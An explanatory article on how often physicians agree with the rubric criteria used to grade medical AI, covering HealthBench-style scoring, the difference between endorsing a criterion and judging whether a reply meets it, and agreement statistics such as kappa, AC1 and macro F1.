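# How often physicians agree with the criteria other physicians write for grading medical AI

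## What a medical rubric criterion is and what agreeing with it means

A rubric for grading medical AI is a list of criteria. Each criterion is a short statement, usually written by a physician, about what an answer to a health question should or should not contain. A grader, sometimes a physician but more often a second language model, reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The criteria carry points, which add up to a score.

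Older tests relied mostly on multiple-choice questions, many of them from doctors' exams. By 2025 AI models were scoring close to 100% on these, according to Ethan Goh of Stanford in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A patient's message about a swollen ankle doesn't come with an answer key the way an exam question does, so the rubric has to serve as the key, and it is only as good as the judgment of the physicians who wrote it. Other physicians may not share that judgment, and there are two different ways of asking them whether they do.

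### From a conversation to a score

In an invented case, a man tells a chatbot that he rolled his ankle playing football yesterday. It is swollen and bruised, but he can walk on it, and he wants to know what to do. The chatbot replies that this is probably a sprain, suggests ibuprofen, recommends two weeks of complete rest, and advises him to have the ankle examined if he can no longer take four steps on it. A physician has written four criteria for this conversation.

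| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises an examination if the user cannot take four steps | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Asks about stomach ulcers, kidney disease and blood thinners before suggesting ibuprofen | +5 | No | 0 |
| Advises complete rest for two weeks | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Encourages gentle walking in the first few days | −6 | No | 0 |

The reply earns 11 points. The maximum is 16, the sum of the positive values, so the reply's score is 11/16, or about 0.69.

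The last criterion is negative, which means that a reply meets it by doing something the criterion's author considers a fault. A reply that encouraged walking would lose 6 points, and one that didn't mention walking would neither gain nor lose any.

In symbols, let $w_{ij}$ be the points attached to criterion $j$ in conversation $i$, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score for the conversation is

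$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\, w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes this HealthBench formula and the rest of the procedure. Point values run from −10 to +10, excluding zero. A model's overall score is the plain average of $s_i$ over all conversations, so a conversation with three criteria counts as much as one with twenty. Only this average is clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so a single conversation can score below zero.

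For example, in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their own company's medical assistant on a question about a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed would not stop. Of the four criteria they print, one gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first sentence or two. Another takes away 10 points if the response "fails to direct the user to call emergency". The assistant never said to call anyone, so it earned nothing on the first criterion and lost 10 points for meeting the negative one. It earned 7 points for mentioning fluids and nothing on the fourth criterion, because it left out a drug dose. Its score on the four criteria was −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

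Unlike the standard procedure, their scoring code then raises each response's negative score to zero before averaging. Two conversations that score −0.5 and 0.6 average 0.05 under the standard procedure and 0.3 under theirs, so scores from the two procedures are not comparable.

### HealthBench and its two sorts of criteria

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, and most later work on medical rubrics uses it as a point of comparison. It contains 5,000 conversations, some synthetic and some from people deliberately probing models for weaknesses. According to Fierce Healthcare, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it, and its rubrics contain 48,562 distinct criteria. The original grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but not everyone who reports a HealthBench score uses it. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a widely available version, uses the smaller GPT-4o mini by default.

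According to the same documentation, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% concern accuracy. The rest concern awareness of context, quality of communication and following instructions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. In its selection of questions, the median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria were negative.

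Nearly all of the 48,562 criteria are case-specific, meaning that a physician wrote them for one conversation. Agnoli and colleagues quote one that takes off 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. A small group, the consensus criteria, are general statements that recur across many conversations, such as that advice to seek emergency care should come early and clearly. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 34 of them, with 30 distinct wordings. HealthBench Consensus is the subset of 3,671 conversations, out of 5,000, that have at least one positive consensus criterion. OpenAI labels that subset "Validated by 2+ Physicians" on a chart of model results that gives the full benchmark no such label.

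Other benchmarks separate general criteria from case-specific ones less sharply. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) attaches exactly 30 criteria to each of 2,500 Chinese cases and mixes the two kinds. Roughly 42% of its criteria occur in a single case and about 60% occur in 20 cases or fewer, so many fall somewhere between the two kinds. The HealthBench distinction is still useful for questions of agreement, because a general statement approved by several physicians has had a kind of scrutiny that a criterion about warfarin, written by one physician for one patient, may never have had.

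### Two ways for physicians to agree

Suppose two more physicians look at the ankle case. For each criterion, they could say whether it belongs in the rubric or whether the reply meets it. A physician who says it belongs is endorsing the criterion, which means they think it is correct and should count. Deciding whether the reply meets it is a met/not-met judgment about that one reply, which a physician can make without endorsing the criterion.

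An expert can endorse a criterion without seeing a response. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had two medical experts judge 272 model-written criteria on matters such as medical validity and clinical relevance. The experts saw the patient questions the criteria belonged to but no responses, so they could not have judged whether a criterion was met or not met.

Suppose the two physicians reading the ankle rubric accept the criterion about four steps and the one about ibuprofen. Both reject the other two because current advice for a mild sprain is to start moving early, and the rubric's author seems to have learned the opposite. The four criteria then fall into four different cells.

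| | The reply meets it | The reply does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| **Both physicians endorse the criterion** | Examination if he cannot take four steps | Questions before suggesting ibuprofen |
| **Both physicians reject the criterion** | Complete rest for two weeks | Penalty for encouraging gentle walking |

The reply fails the ibuprofen criterion, which is a good one, and meets the criterion on rest, which is a bad one. The two physicians agree that it meets the rest criterion because it contains the words "complete rest for two weeks", and they agree on all four met/not-met judgments. A study of those judgments would report 100% agreement between physicians, but a study of whether they endorse the criteria would find that they reject half the rubric.

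The physicians can also agree about the rubric but disagree about the response. Suppose the reply had said to take ibuprofen "unless you have stomach problems". Both physicians would still endorse the ibuprofen criterion, but one might count that phrase as asking about ulcers and the other might not.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. Two physicians who had not worked on a given case then reviewed its criteria and graded one model's response in the same sitting. Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria without change, but they agreed on whether the response met the criteria only 75.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.51.

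Part of that gap arises because a specialist had already selected and revised the criteria before the reviewers saw them, and when reviewers approve almost everything, two of them will match most of the time by chance. Still, the result shows that one figure can't substitute for the other. The same pattern appears in *PRBench*, a benchmark for law and finance (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). Independent experts found its criteria justified 93.9% of the time, while two experts grading the same responses reached a kappa of 0.589.

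In practice, a physician's opinion of a criterion can affect their judgment of whether a response meets it. A physician who thinks a criterion is foolish may apply it grudgingly, or read it so generously that it becomes sensible. Endorsing a criterion can also mean more than thinking it is correct. Akyürek and colleagues wanted criteria to be correct, but also to test one thing at a time and not to penalise the same mistake twice. The two haemophilia criteria come close to breaking that last rule, since a response that never mentions calling for help loses out on both. A physician could reasonably accept each criterion alone but object to using them together.

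### What most published figures measure

Most published figures for "physician agreement" on medical rubrics concern judgments of whether a response met a criterion. The largest set of these judgments comes with HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas describe 60,896 of them from 186 physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. The physicians could choose only "met" or "not met", so they had no way to object to the criterion itself. The judgments cover only the 34 consensus criteria, not the tens of thousands of case-specific ones.

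The imbalance has a practical cause. A developer who wants a model to do the grading needs physicians' met/not-met judgments to check the model against, but doesn't immediately need their opinion of the rubric. The word "agreement" often refers to that check. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports 80.1% average agreement between three experts and an automated grader over 108 responses. *RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.787 between its grading system and a panel of six experts. These figures are respectable for a grader, but they don't measure how many of the criteria another physician would have struck out.

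### Reliability and validity

In the terms of measurement theory, met/not-met agreement is evidence of reliability, the extent to which repeated or independent judgments give the same answer. Endorsement bears on validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, in this case good medical help.

A rubric can be perfectly reliable and still rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose a second reply to the man with the ankle asks about ulcers, kidneys and blood thinners, tells him when to have the ankle examined, and encourages gentle walking as the pain allows. The two physicians would prefer this reply, but on the rubric as written it earns 7 + 5 − 6 = 6 points out of 16, or 0.38, against 0.69 for the reply that prescribed two weeks of rest. Without the two criteria the physicians reject, the second reply scores 12/12 and the original 7/12. The graders applied the rubric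 correctly, so their agreement about the replies would not have exposed the fault in its criteria.

A criterion that physicians endorse can also be wrong. Two physicians who had both learned the older advice about rest would have endorsed the whole rubric, and both would have been wrong. Something similar seems to happen occasionally with real criteria. HealthBench Professional is a later benchmark that draws on clinicians' real chats. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI research neglects treatment outcomes, compared the benchmark's 1,135 criteria with medical guidelines and classified 28 as contradicting them.

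Approving criteria one at a time also doesn't reveal what the rubric is missing. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) borrows two ideas from the theory of testing, that a rubric can leave out part of what it should cover and that it can give weight to irrelevant things. The ankle rubric, for example, has no criterion for tenderness over the bone, which is another standard reason to X-ray an injured ankle. A physician could agree with every criterion without noticing that omission.

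### From test scores to training

A faulty criterion in a test distorts the score. The same criteria are now also used in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that earn a higher reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained models on 4,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and kept the other 1,000 for testing. *MetaRubric* (2026) used conversations outside HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult ones, for training and validation. Zhu and colleagues, who sample eight responses to each question, point out that an incorrect criterion applies to all eight. If the ankle rubric were the reward, a model would earn more by telling people with mild sprains to stay off their feet for two weeks.

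## Choosing and calculating an agreement figure

Endorsing a criterion and judging whether a reply meets it are different tasks that produce the same kind of data. Two physicians each give one of two answers about every item, and the counts of their paired answers form a table with four cells. An agreement figure summarizes those four counts in one number. The usual choices for medical rubrics are raw agreement, Cohen's kappa, Gwet's AC1 and macro F1, which can differ enough on the same table to mislead a reader who sees only one.

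### Filling in the table

Borgohain and Mariathas publish the two rates needed to build such a table for HealthBench. Physicians answered "met" in 77.0% of their judgments, and they split on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. If every case had exactly two raters, and both answered "met" equally often, each would mark 1,540 out of 2,000 cases as met. They would split on 450 cases, and because their rates are equal, each would answer "met" in 225 of those. That leaves 1,315 cases that both would mark as met and 235 that both would mark as not met.

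| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First physician: met** | 1,315 | 225 | 1,540 |
| **First physician: not met** | 225 | 235 | 460 |
| **Total** | 1,540 | 460 | 2,000 |

This table and the figures calculated from it below are original arithmetic on the two published rates, not results that Borgohain and Mariathas report. The table assumes two raters per case. Most cases had two, but some had as many as five. Counting pairs of physicians instead of whole cases lowers the disagreement from 22.5% to about 22.0%, which would change none of the figures below by more than 0.02.

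In the formulas, $a$ is the number of items that both physicians mark as met, $d$ is the number that both mark as not met, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers for the two kinds of disagreement, and $N$ is the total number of items.

### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two answers match:

$$p_o = \frac{a+d}{N} = \frac{1315+235}{2000} = 0.775$$

Percent agreement is easy to understand, and every report should include it. Its weakness is that a grader can score well without reading the reply. Someone who marked every HealthBench criterion as met would match a randomly chosen physician 77.0% of the time, half a percentage point less than another physician does.

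### Cohen's kappa

Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach if they answered independently, each at their own usual rate. Write $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ for the shares of items that the two physicians mark as met. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \pi_A\pi_B + (1-\pi_A)(1-\pi_B)$$

Two independent raters who each answer "met" 77% of the time would both say "met" on 0.77 × 0.77 = 59.3% of cases and both say "not met" on 0.23 × 0.23 = 5.3%. So $p_e$ is 0.646, and

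$$\kappa = \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

The physicians' agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. The grader who always answers "met" scores exactly 0.

When the two rates are equal, kappa also equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, here 1 − 0.225/0.354. The expected disagreement is largest when half the answers are "met" and shrinks as one answer becomes more common than the other. The same observed disagreement of 22.5% would give a kappa of 0.55 if half the answers were "met", but only 0.12 if 85% were.

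*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in physicians' ratings. Ten physicians marked models' answers to the same 200 questions as correct or incorrect. For answers from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, pairs of physicians agreed 89.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.618. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, they agreed 82.9% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.656. Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so two physicians could often match just by both expecting a wrong answer.

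Kappa can itself be misleadingly high when a study pools different criteria into one table. Suppose half the judgments concern a criterion that 95% of replies meet and half concern one that 55% meet. Two raters who answer at random at those rates get a kappa of 0 on each criterion but 0.21 on the combined table, only because both know that replies usually meet the first one. The HealthBench table pools 34 consensus criteria, so some of its 0.36 may reflect the raters' knowledge of which criteria are easy to meet rather than their reading of each reply.

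### Gwet's AC1

Many people distrust kappa because it can be low when raters nearly always agree. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* describes this as a long-standing complaint among clinicians and researchers. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy. The formula has the same shape, with a different quantity subtracted:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - \gamma}{1 - \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{\pi_A+\pi_B}{2}$$

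For HealthBench, $\gamma$ is 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354, so

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.775 - 0.354}{1 - 0.354} \approx 0.65$$

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain how Gwet derived $\gamma$. Gwet assumed that raters are certain about some items and guess on the rest, with even odds for each answer. Raters agree by chance when at least one of them guesses and their answers still match, which happens on half of the items where anyone guesses. The share of items where anyone guesses can't be observed, so Gwet approximated it by $4\pi(1-\pi)$ and took half of that as $\gamma$. The approximated share is 1 when the answers divide evenly and close to 0 when nearly all of them are the same.

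AC1 is based on the assumption that when most answers are the same, the raters were mostly sure. That is sometimes true, but a reviewer who keeps marking "met" without reading carefully produces the same pattern.

Vach and Gerke mainly object that $\gamma$ is an expected *disagreement*. In the HealthBench example, 0.354 is the disagreement that two independent raters would produce, 1 − 0.646. With raw agreement held fixed, AC1 therefore rises as the answers become more lopsided, while kappa falls. In one of their examples, two raters each give the positive answer 90% of the time and never both give the negative answer to the same item. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

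The grader who always answers "met" scores well on this measure. Against a physician who answers "met" 77% of the time, $\pi$ is 0.885, $\gamma$ is 0.204, and AC1 is 0.71, higher than the 0.65 between two physicians who read the replies.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, take the opposite view and recommend AC1 in all circumstances. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88, and they consider AC1 the sensible figure because the evaluators mostly agreed. However, one evaluator found no community trials and the other two found four and six, so there was no trial that all three classified as a community trial. If the purpose was to find community trials, the low kappa was more useful as a warning.

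AC1 stays close to raw agreement and describes how often two physicians will match on a similar set of items, while kappa describes how well they agree on which items are the exceptions. Rubrics are meant to distinguish good replies from bad ones, so kappa is usually closer to what a benchmark's users need to know, as long as the exceptions are common enough to estimate it.

### Macro F1

Macro F1 comes from machine learning, where it compares a classifier's answers with the correct ones. HealthBench uses it to compare its model grader with physicians. It calculates a separate score for each answer and takes the plain average:

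$$\text{F1}_{\text{met}} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}, \qquad \text{F1}_{\text{not met}} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

In the HealthBench table, agreement on "met" is 2630/3080 = 0.854 and agreement on "not met" is 470/920 = 0.511, for an average of about 0.68. The two figures are more informative than their average. When one physician answers "met", the other does too 85% of the time, but when one answers "not met", the other agrees only 51% of the time, compared with 23% if the second physician were answering independently.

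Both answers count equally towards the overall score, even if one is rarer, so a grader cannot score well by always giving the more common one. A grader that always answers "met" scores 0.87 on "met" and 0 on "not met", for an average of 0.44.

Macro F1 does make agreement look better than kappa does. A little algebra shows that when two raters have equal rates,

$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{1+\kappa}{2}$$

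so chance level is 0.5, and the HealthBench figure of 0.68 is the same result as the kappa of 0.36 on a different scale. The met/not-met judgments in the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench fit the formula exactly. Hisada and colleagues report a kappa of 0.512 and a macro F1 of 0.756, having counted each pair of physicians in both directions, which makes the two rates equal. A model grader's rate can be quite different from the physicians', and then the relation is only approximate.

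### When nearly every answer is the same

The same Japanese study gives a much more lopsided table. The two reviewers of each case could either approve a criterion or flag it for a fix. Both approved 955 of the 1,020 criteria, and at least one flagged the other 65. Raw agreement was 93.7%.

Agreement of 93.7% means the two reviewers agreed on 956 of the 1,020 criteria. Neither flagged 955 of them, so they must have both flagged just one. The study reports 68 flags in all, so even if it calculated agreement differently, they can't both have flagged more than three. If each reviewer alone flagged half of the other 64, the table is as follows.

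| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer approves** | 955 | 32 | 987 |
| **First reviewer flags** | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| **Total** | 987 | 33 | 1,020 |

Each reviewer flags 33 criteria, or 3.2% of them. If they chose at random, they would be expected to share 33 × 33/1,020, or about 1.07 flags. They shared one. For kappa, the expected agreement is 0.968² + 0.032² = 0.9374 and the observed agreement is 0.9373, so kappa is −0.002, effectively zero. Even with three shared flags, kappa would only reach 0.06. For AC1, $\gamma$ is 0.063, so AC1 is (0.937 − 0.063)/(1 − 0.063) ≈ 0.93. Macro F1 is 0.50.

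Kappa can be near zero even when raters almost always agree, if one answer is so common that chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. Hisada and colleagues acknowledge the near-zero kappa. They interpret the high raw agreement as a sign that the criteria were good, and don't claim that it measures the reviewers' reliability.

That reading depends on the reviewers being able to recognise a bad criterion, and neither number shows whether they could. Two people who each flagged 33 criteria at random would also be expected to get an AC1 of 0.93. A kappa of zero is also consistent with two excellent reviewers who flagged a few criteria on matters of taste, because a specialist had already reviewed the list and left almost nothing to find. There is some evidence that the flags weren't arbitrary. Reviewers flagged 14.1% of the criteria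 that the specialist had left as plain machine translations and 5.0% of those that a language model had drafted for Japan, although they couldn't see how each criterion had been produced.

A better test would include criteria known to be bad. Suppose 100 criteria with deliberate errors had been added, and each reviewer had caught 80 of them, including 64 that both caught. If the reviewers judged the original 1,020 as before, the combined table would have 959 joint approvals, 65 joint flags and 96 splits. Kappa would rise from zero to 0.53, while AC1 would fall from 0.93 to 0.90. Both changes would come from the different mix of criteria, since the reviewers would be no better or worse than before.

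### Comparing studies, and putting words to kappa

The two HealthBench-style sets of met/not-met judgments can be listed alongside the endorsement figures. Some entries are published, and the rest are calculated using the formulas above.

| Judgments | Share "met" or "approved" | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, met/not-met | 77% | 77.5% | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
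| Japanese adaptation, met/not-met | 48% | 75.6% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Japanese adaptation, endorsement | 97% | 93.7% | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

In the first two rows, the HealthBench physicians have higher raw agreement and AC1, while the Japanese physicians have higher kappa and macro F1. The answers in the second row divide almost evenly, and kappa and AC1 coincide. For this reason, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against comparing kappa values between studies except in broad terms.

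Papers often replace the agreement figure with a word. The usual labels come from Landis and Koch (1977). *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* calls a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". By these labels, agreement on the HealthBench table is "fair" when measured by kappa and "substantial" when measured by AC1. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should apply the scale to AC1, whose values are nearly always larger than kappa's.

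Even for kappa, the labels have little basis. Landis and Koch described their divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. Zec and colleagues, citing another paper by the same two statisticians, instead count anything below 0.4 as discordance, which would include the "fair" 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas mention that the field trials for DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, rated a kappa of 0.28 for major depression as "questionable", although Landis and Koch would have called it "fair" too.

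*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text, explains that what counts as good agreement depends on the purpose of the assessment. A kappa of 0.36 might be tolerable for comparing two models' average scores over thousands of conversations, where individual physicians' errors partly cancel, but it would be alarming if one physician's judgment decided whether a reply was safe to send to a patient.

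### What to publish with an agreement figure

Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more measures, which should lead to the same conclusion. This is sensible if the measures are different enough. Raw agreement and AC1 will usually lead to the same conclusion because AC1 stays close to raw agreement, and so will kappa and macro F1 because one is nearly a rescaling of the other. Philipp and colleagues also report PABAK, an adjusted kappa. When there are two possible answers, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information to a paper that gives raw agreement.

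The two-by-two table is better than any selection of these figures, since a reader can calculate all of them from its four counts. If there is no room for the table, the "met" rate and the raw agreement allow a reconstruction like the one for HealthBench. Without the table or those two figures, an agreement figure can be hard to interpret. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, uses AC1 to compare a panel of physicians with model graders. For GPT-5 as the grader, AC1 was 0.768 on positive criteria and 0.920 on negative ones, which describe faults. The higher figure doesn't necessarily show better agreement about faults, because AC1 would also be 0.92 if the panel and the grader each marked about 4% of the negative criteria as met, entirely at random. Readers need the "met" rate for each kind of criterion to judge how seriously to take the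 difference, so it makes sense to give separate tables for positive and negative criteria.

A report also needs the number of raters per item, and should say whether "agreement" means that all of them agreed or that a pair did. If one of five raters dissents, agreement is no longer unanimous, but six of the ten pairs still agree. Confusing the two measures can produce inconsistent figures. For the trials example, Zec and colleagues give an observed agreement of 0.842 and an AC1 of 0.881, but AC1 can never exceed the raw agreement used to calculate it. The first figure seems to be the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed (48 of 57, or 84.2%), while the AC1 seems to be based on pairwise agreement, which was 89.5%.

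Finally, the agreement figure needs a confidence interval, and the usual formula makes it too narrow because it assumes that the judgments are independent. In the Japanese study, 911 met/not-met judgments came from fewer than 80 conversations, about a dozen from each, and all the judgments in a conversation concerned the same reply. If that reply was vague, the physicians were likely to disagree on several criteria at once. Treating the 911 judgments as independent gives a margin of about ±2.8 percentage points around the 75.6% agreement. If disagreements within a conversation had a correlation of only 0.1, the margin would be about ±4.0 points.

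The standard remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole conversations. A computer randomly draws as many conversations as the original study had, with replacement, keeps all the judgments of each one, and recalculates the agreement figure. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Philipp and colleagues did this with their 200 questions, keeping all ten physicians' ratings of a question together, and got an interval of 0.595 to 0.713 around the kappa of 0.656. This interval accounts only for variation in the questions, so the kappa from a different panel of physicians could well fall outside it.

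## Asking physicians whether a criterion belongs in the rubric

A high endorsement rate can mean that the criteria are good or that the study made it hard to object. Some studies let a single author decide whether a criterion belongs, while others have a panel vote on each one. Few studies report how many criteria physicians rejected, so the procedure is often the only evidence readers have.

### When the author is the only judge

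The weakest arrangement is a rubric that one clinician writes and no other clinician reviews. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) uses this arrangement, with an added test, for Hyperscribe, a system that drafts notes of medical visits. A clinician reads the transcript of a visit, compares three to five notes from different versions of the system, and picks the best and the worst. The same clinician then writes the rubric, which counts as valid if an automated grader using it scores the best note above the worst in three separate runs.

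This test shows when a rubric fails to express its author's judgment, but not when that judgment is mistaken. The ankle rubric would have passed because its author believed in two weeks of rest.

### A second physician and a senior audit

For ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, Zheng and colleagues had a physician other than the author review every case. The 141 physicians worked in three groups, and the depth of review varied. In the largest group, which produced about 1,800 cases, physicians reviewed the cases of colleagues in their own specialty, and senior physicians also checked 10% to 30% of each author's work, depending on its quality. In a group that produced about 500 cases, reviewers checked the format of every case but the medical content of only about 80%.

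Writing a case took 8 to 16 physician-hours, and independent review took another 2 to 4. That is four to eight minutes of review for each of the case's 30 criteria, minus any time the reviewer spent on the case description and reference answer.

The team then removed cases that were too easy for models, and senior clinicians audited about 20% of the rest. They checked whether the rubrics were correct, necessary, consistent and in line with Chinese and international guidelines. The team revised or removed cases that failed.

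Auditing a fifth of the cases repairs faults only in that fifth, so the audit is more useful for estimating the quality of the rest. If auditors read 500 of 2,500 cases and found a faulty criterion in 50, a reader could expect about 200 more such cases among the 2,000 they didn't read. In describing their quality control, Zheng and colleagues report that senior clinicians reviewed cases but not how many faults they found.

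### Two independent reviewers in Japan

Hisada and colleagues, who adapted HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine, give the most detailed published account of endorsement. Their reviewers saw each criterion only after a language model and a specialist had worked on it.

First, GPT-5.5 translated the conversations and criteria into Japanese, and the team drew 300 candidate cases in which a patient or other layperson asked for advice. GPT-5.5 then searched the web for Japanese sources and drafted a local version of every criterion. It could keep the translation, replace a detail such as an emergency number, or rework a criterion whose premise didn't hold in Japan. The team told it not to change each criterion's points and not to add, delete, merge or split criteria.

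Five specialists reviewed 80 of these cases. For each criterion, the specialist compared the original, the translation and the draft, then adopted one of the two Japanese versions, rewrote the criterion or deleted it. Specialists could also change the points. In the 79 cases included in the benchmark, they adopted the model's draft for 80.7% of 1,030 criteria and the plain translation for 14.5%. They rewrote 4.4% and deleted five.

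Two physicians who had not made the case then reviewed it independently. They could not see whether a criterion was a translation, a model's draft or a specialist's rewrite. They rated each criterion as having no issue, needing a minor or major fix, or deserving deletion. Both approved 93.6% of the criteria without change. At least one physician flagged each of the rest, and the share flagged differed by origin.

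| Origin of the criterion | Criteria reviewed | Flagged by at least one physician | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw translation, kept by the specialist | 149 | 21 | 14.1% |
| Model's draft, adopted by the specialist | 825 | 41 | 5.0% |
| Specialist's rewrite | 45 | 3 | 6.7% |

(The remaining criterion, which a specialist had added, drew no flag.)

These results don't show that the model writes better criteria than specialists do, because the specialists chose which drafts to keep and probably rewrote the harder ones. With three flags among 45 rewrites, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 18%, which includes the rates in both of the other rows. The higher rate for raw translations is better supported, and arose partly because they carried over faults from the original HealthBench criteria.

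Most flags concerned a criterion's structure, medical accuracy, wording or points. Only five criteria still relied on foreign assumptions, and all five looked Japanese at first glance. One named a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the relevant service.

The authors, chiefly the physicians among them, settled all the flags in a final review. They also dropped one case, a request to translate English into French, which left 79 conversations and 1,022 criteria. They reworded 74 criteria based on their review and the physicians' comments. The reviewers had raised only 68 flags, so at least six of the reworded criteria had been approved by two physicians and flagged by nobody.

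Hisada and colleagues caution that the 93.6% reflects the quality of criteria that specialists had already vetted, not of the model's unedited drafts. Physicians in the same project agreed much less on the broader question of how much each rubric needed changing for Japan. Two of them chose between no edits, minor edits and major edits, and they gave the same answer for 43 of 80 rubrics.

### Panel votes

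A panel can also vote on which criteria to keep. Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MedDialogRubrics*, describe such a vote for a benchmark of simulated consultations. A model drafts criteria for the questions a doctor should ask, and automated checks remove weak ones. Three experts then independently vote to keep or delete each remaining criterion and can suggest new wording. A criterion needs two votes to stay. The benchmark has more than 60,000 criteria, which implies at least 120,000 votes to keep, but Gong and colleagues do not report what share the experts discarded.

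HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria are the best-known example of group approval. Neither Borgohain and Mariathas nor OpenAI's chart gives the number of candidates that physicians rejected or the exact votes a criterion needed, although the chart mentions two or more physicians. Group approval was practical because a panel can discuss 34 general statements at length, but not 48,562 separate ones. Physicians also have to agree on whether a general statement suits the conversation it is attached to, since advice about emergency care can be right in general but irrelevant to a question about vitamins. Borgohain and Mariathas mention that a separate consensus process classified HealthBench conversations, for example by whether important context was missing.

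ClinConsensus has a bank of 73 consensus criteria, though "consensus" here doesn't imply a vote. Zheng and colleagues based the criteria on existing metrics, expert interviews and earlier literature, and the physicians used them as a reference when writing rubrics.

Whether a vote is stricter than a review by two people depends on what happens when a physician objects. Suppose each physician notices 20% of faulty criteria and wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones, independently of the others.

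| Procedure | Faulty criteria caught | Sound criteria wrongly caught |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, either can flag | 36% | 9.8% |
| Three voters, two needed to delete | 10.4% | 0.7% |

The vote catches about half as many faults as a single reviewer would. It does better than one reviewer only if each physician notices more than half of the faults, and it never does better than two reviewers who can each flag a criterion on their own. But it does prevent one person's idiosyncratic objection from removing a good criterion. In the Japanese study, the two reviewers hardly ever flagged the same criterion, so requiring both to object would have left nearly all the criteria unchanged. Gong and colleagues reduce the problem by using the experts' written suggestions to revise the criteria that are kept.

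### How much the question matters

Published acceptance rates for medical criteria are scarce. Apart from the Japanese study, the most useful figures come from Zhu and colleagues, whose two medical experts judged 272 criteria that language models had written. The experts answered four separate questions about each criterion:

- whether rewarding it would be medically correct, safe and not misleading
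- whether meeting it would materially improve the answer
- whether it tested one thing only
- whether it added something that the other criteria didn't cover

Zhu and colleagues publish each expert's pass rates and the raw agreement between the two experts. These figures determine the share of criteria both experts passed, which is the number to compare with the 93.6% from Japan.

| Question | First expert: yes | Second expert: yes | Both: yes |
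|---|---|---|---|
| Medically valid | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Adds something distinct | 96.7% | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| Clinically relevant | 93.0% | 92.6% | 89.3% |
| Tests one thing | 85.7% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Yes to all four | 77.9% | 75.7% | 67.3% |

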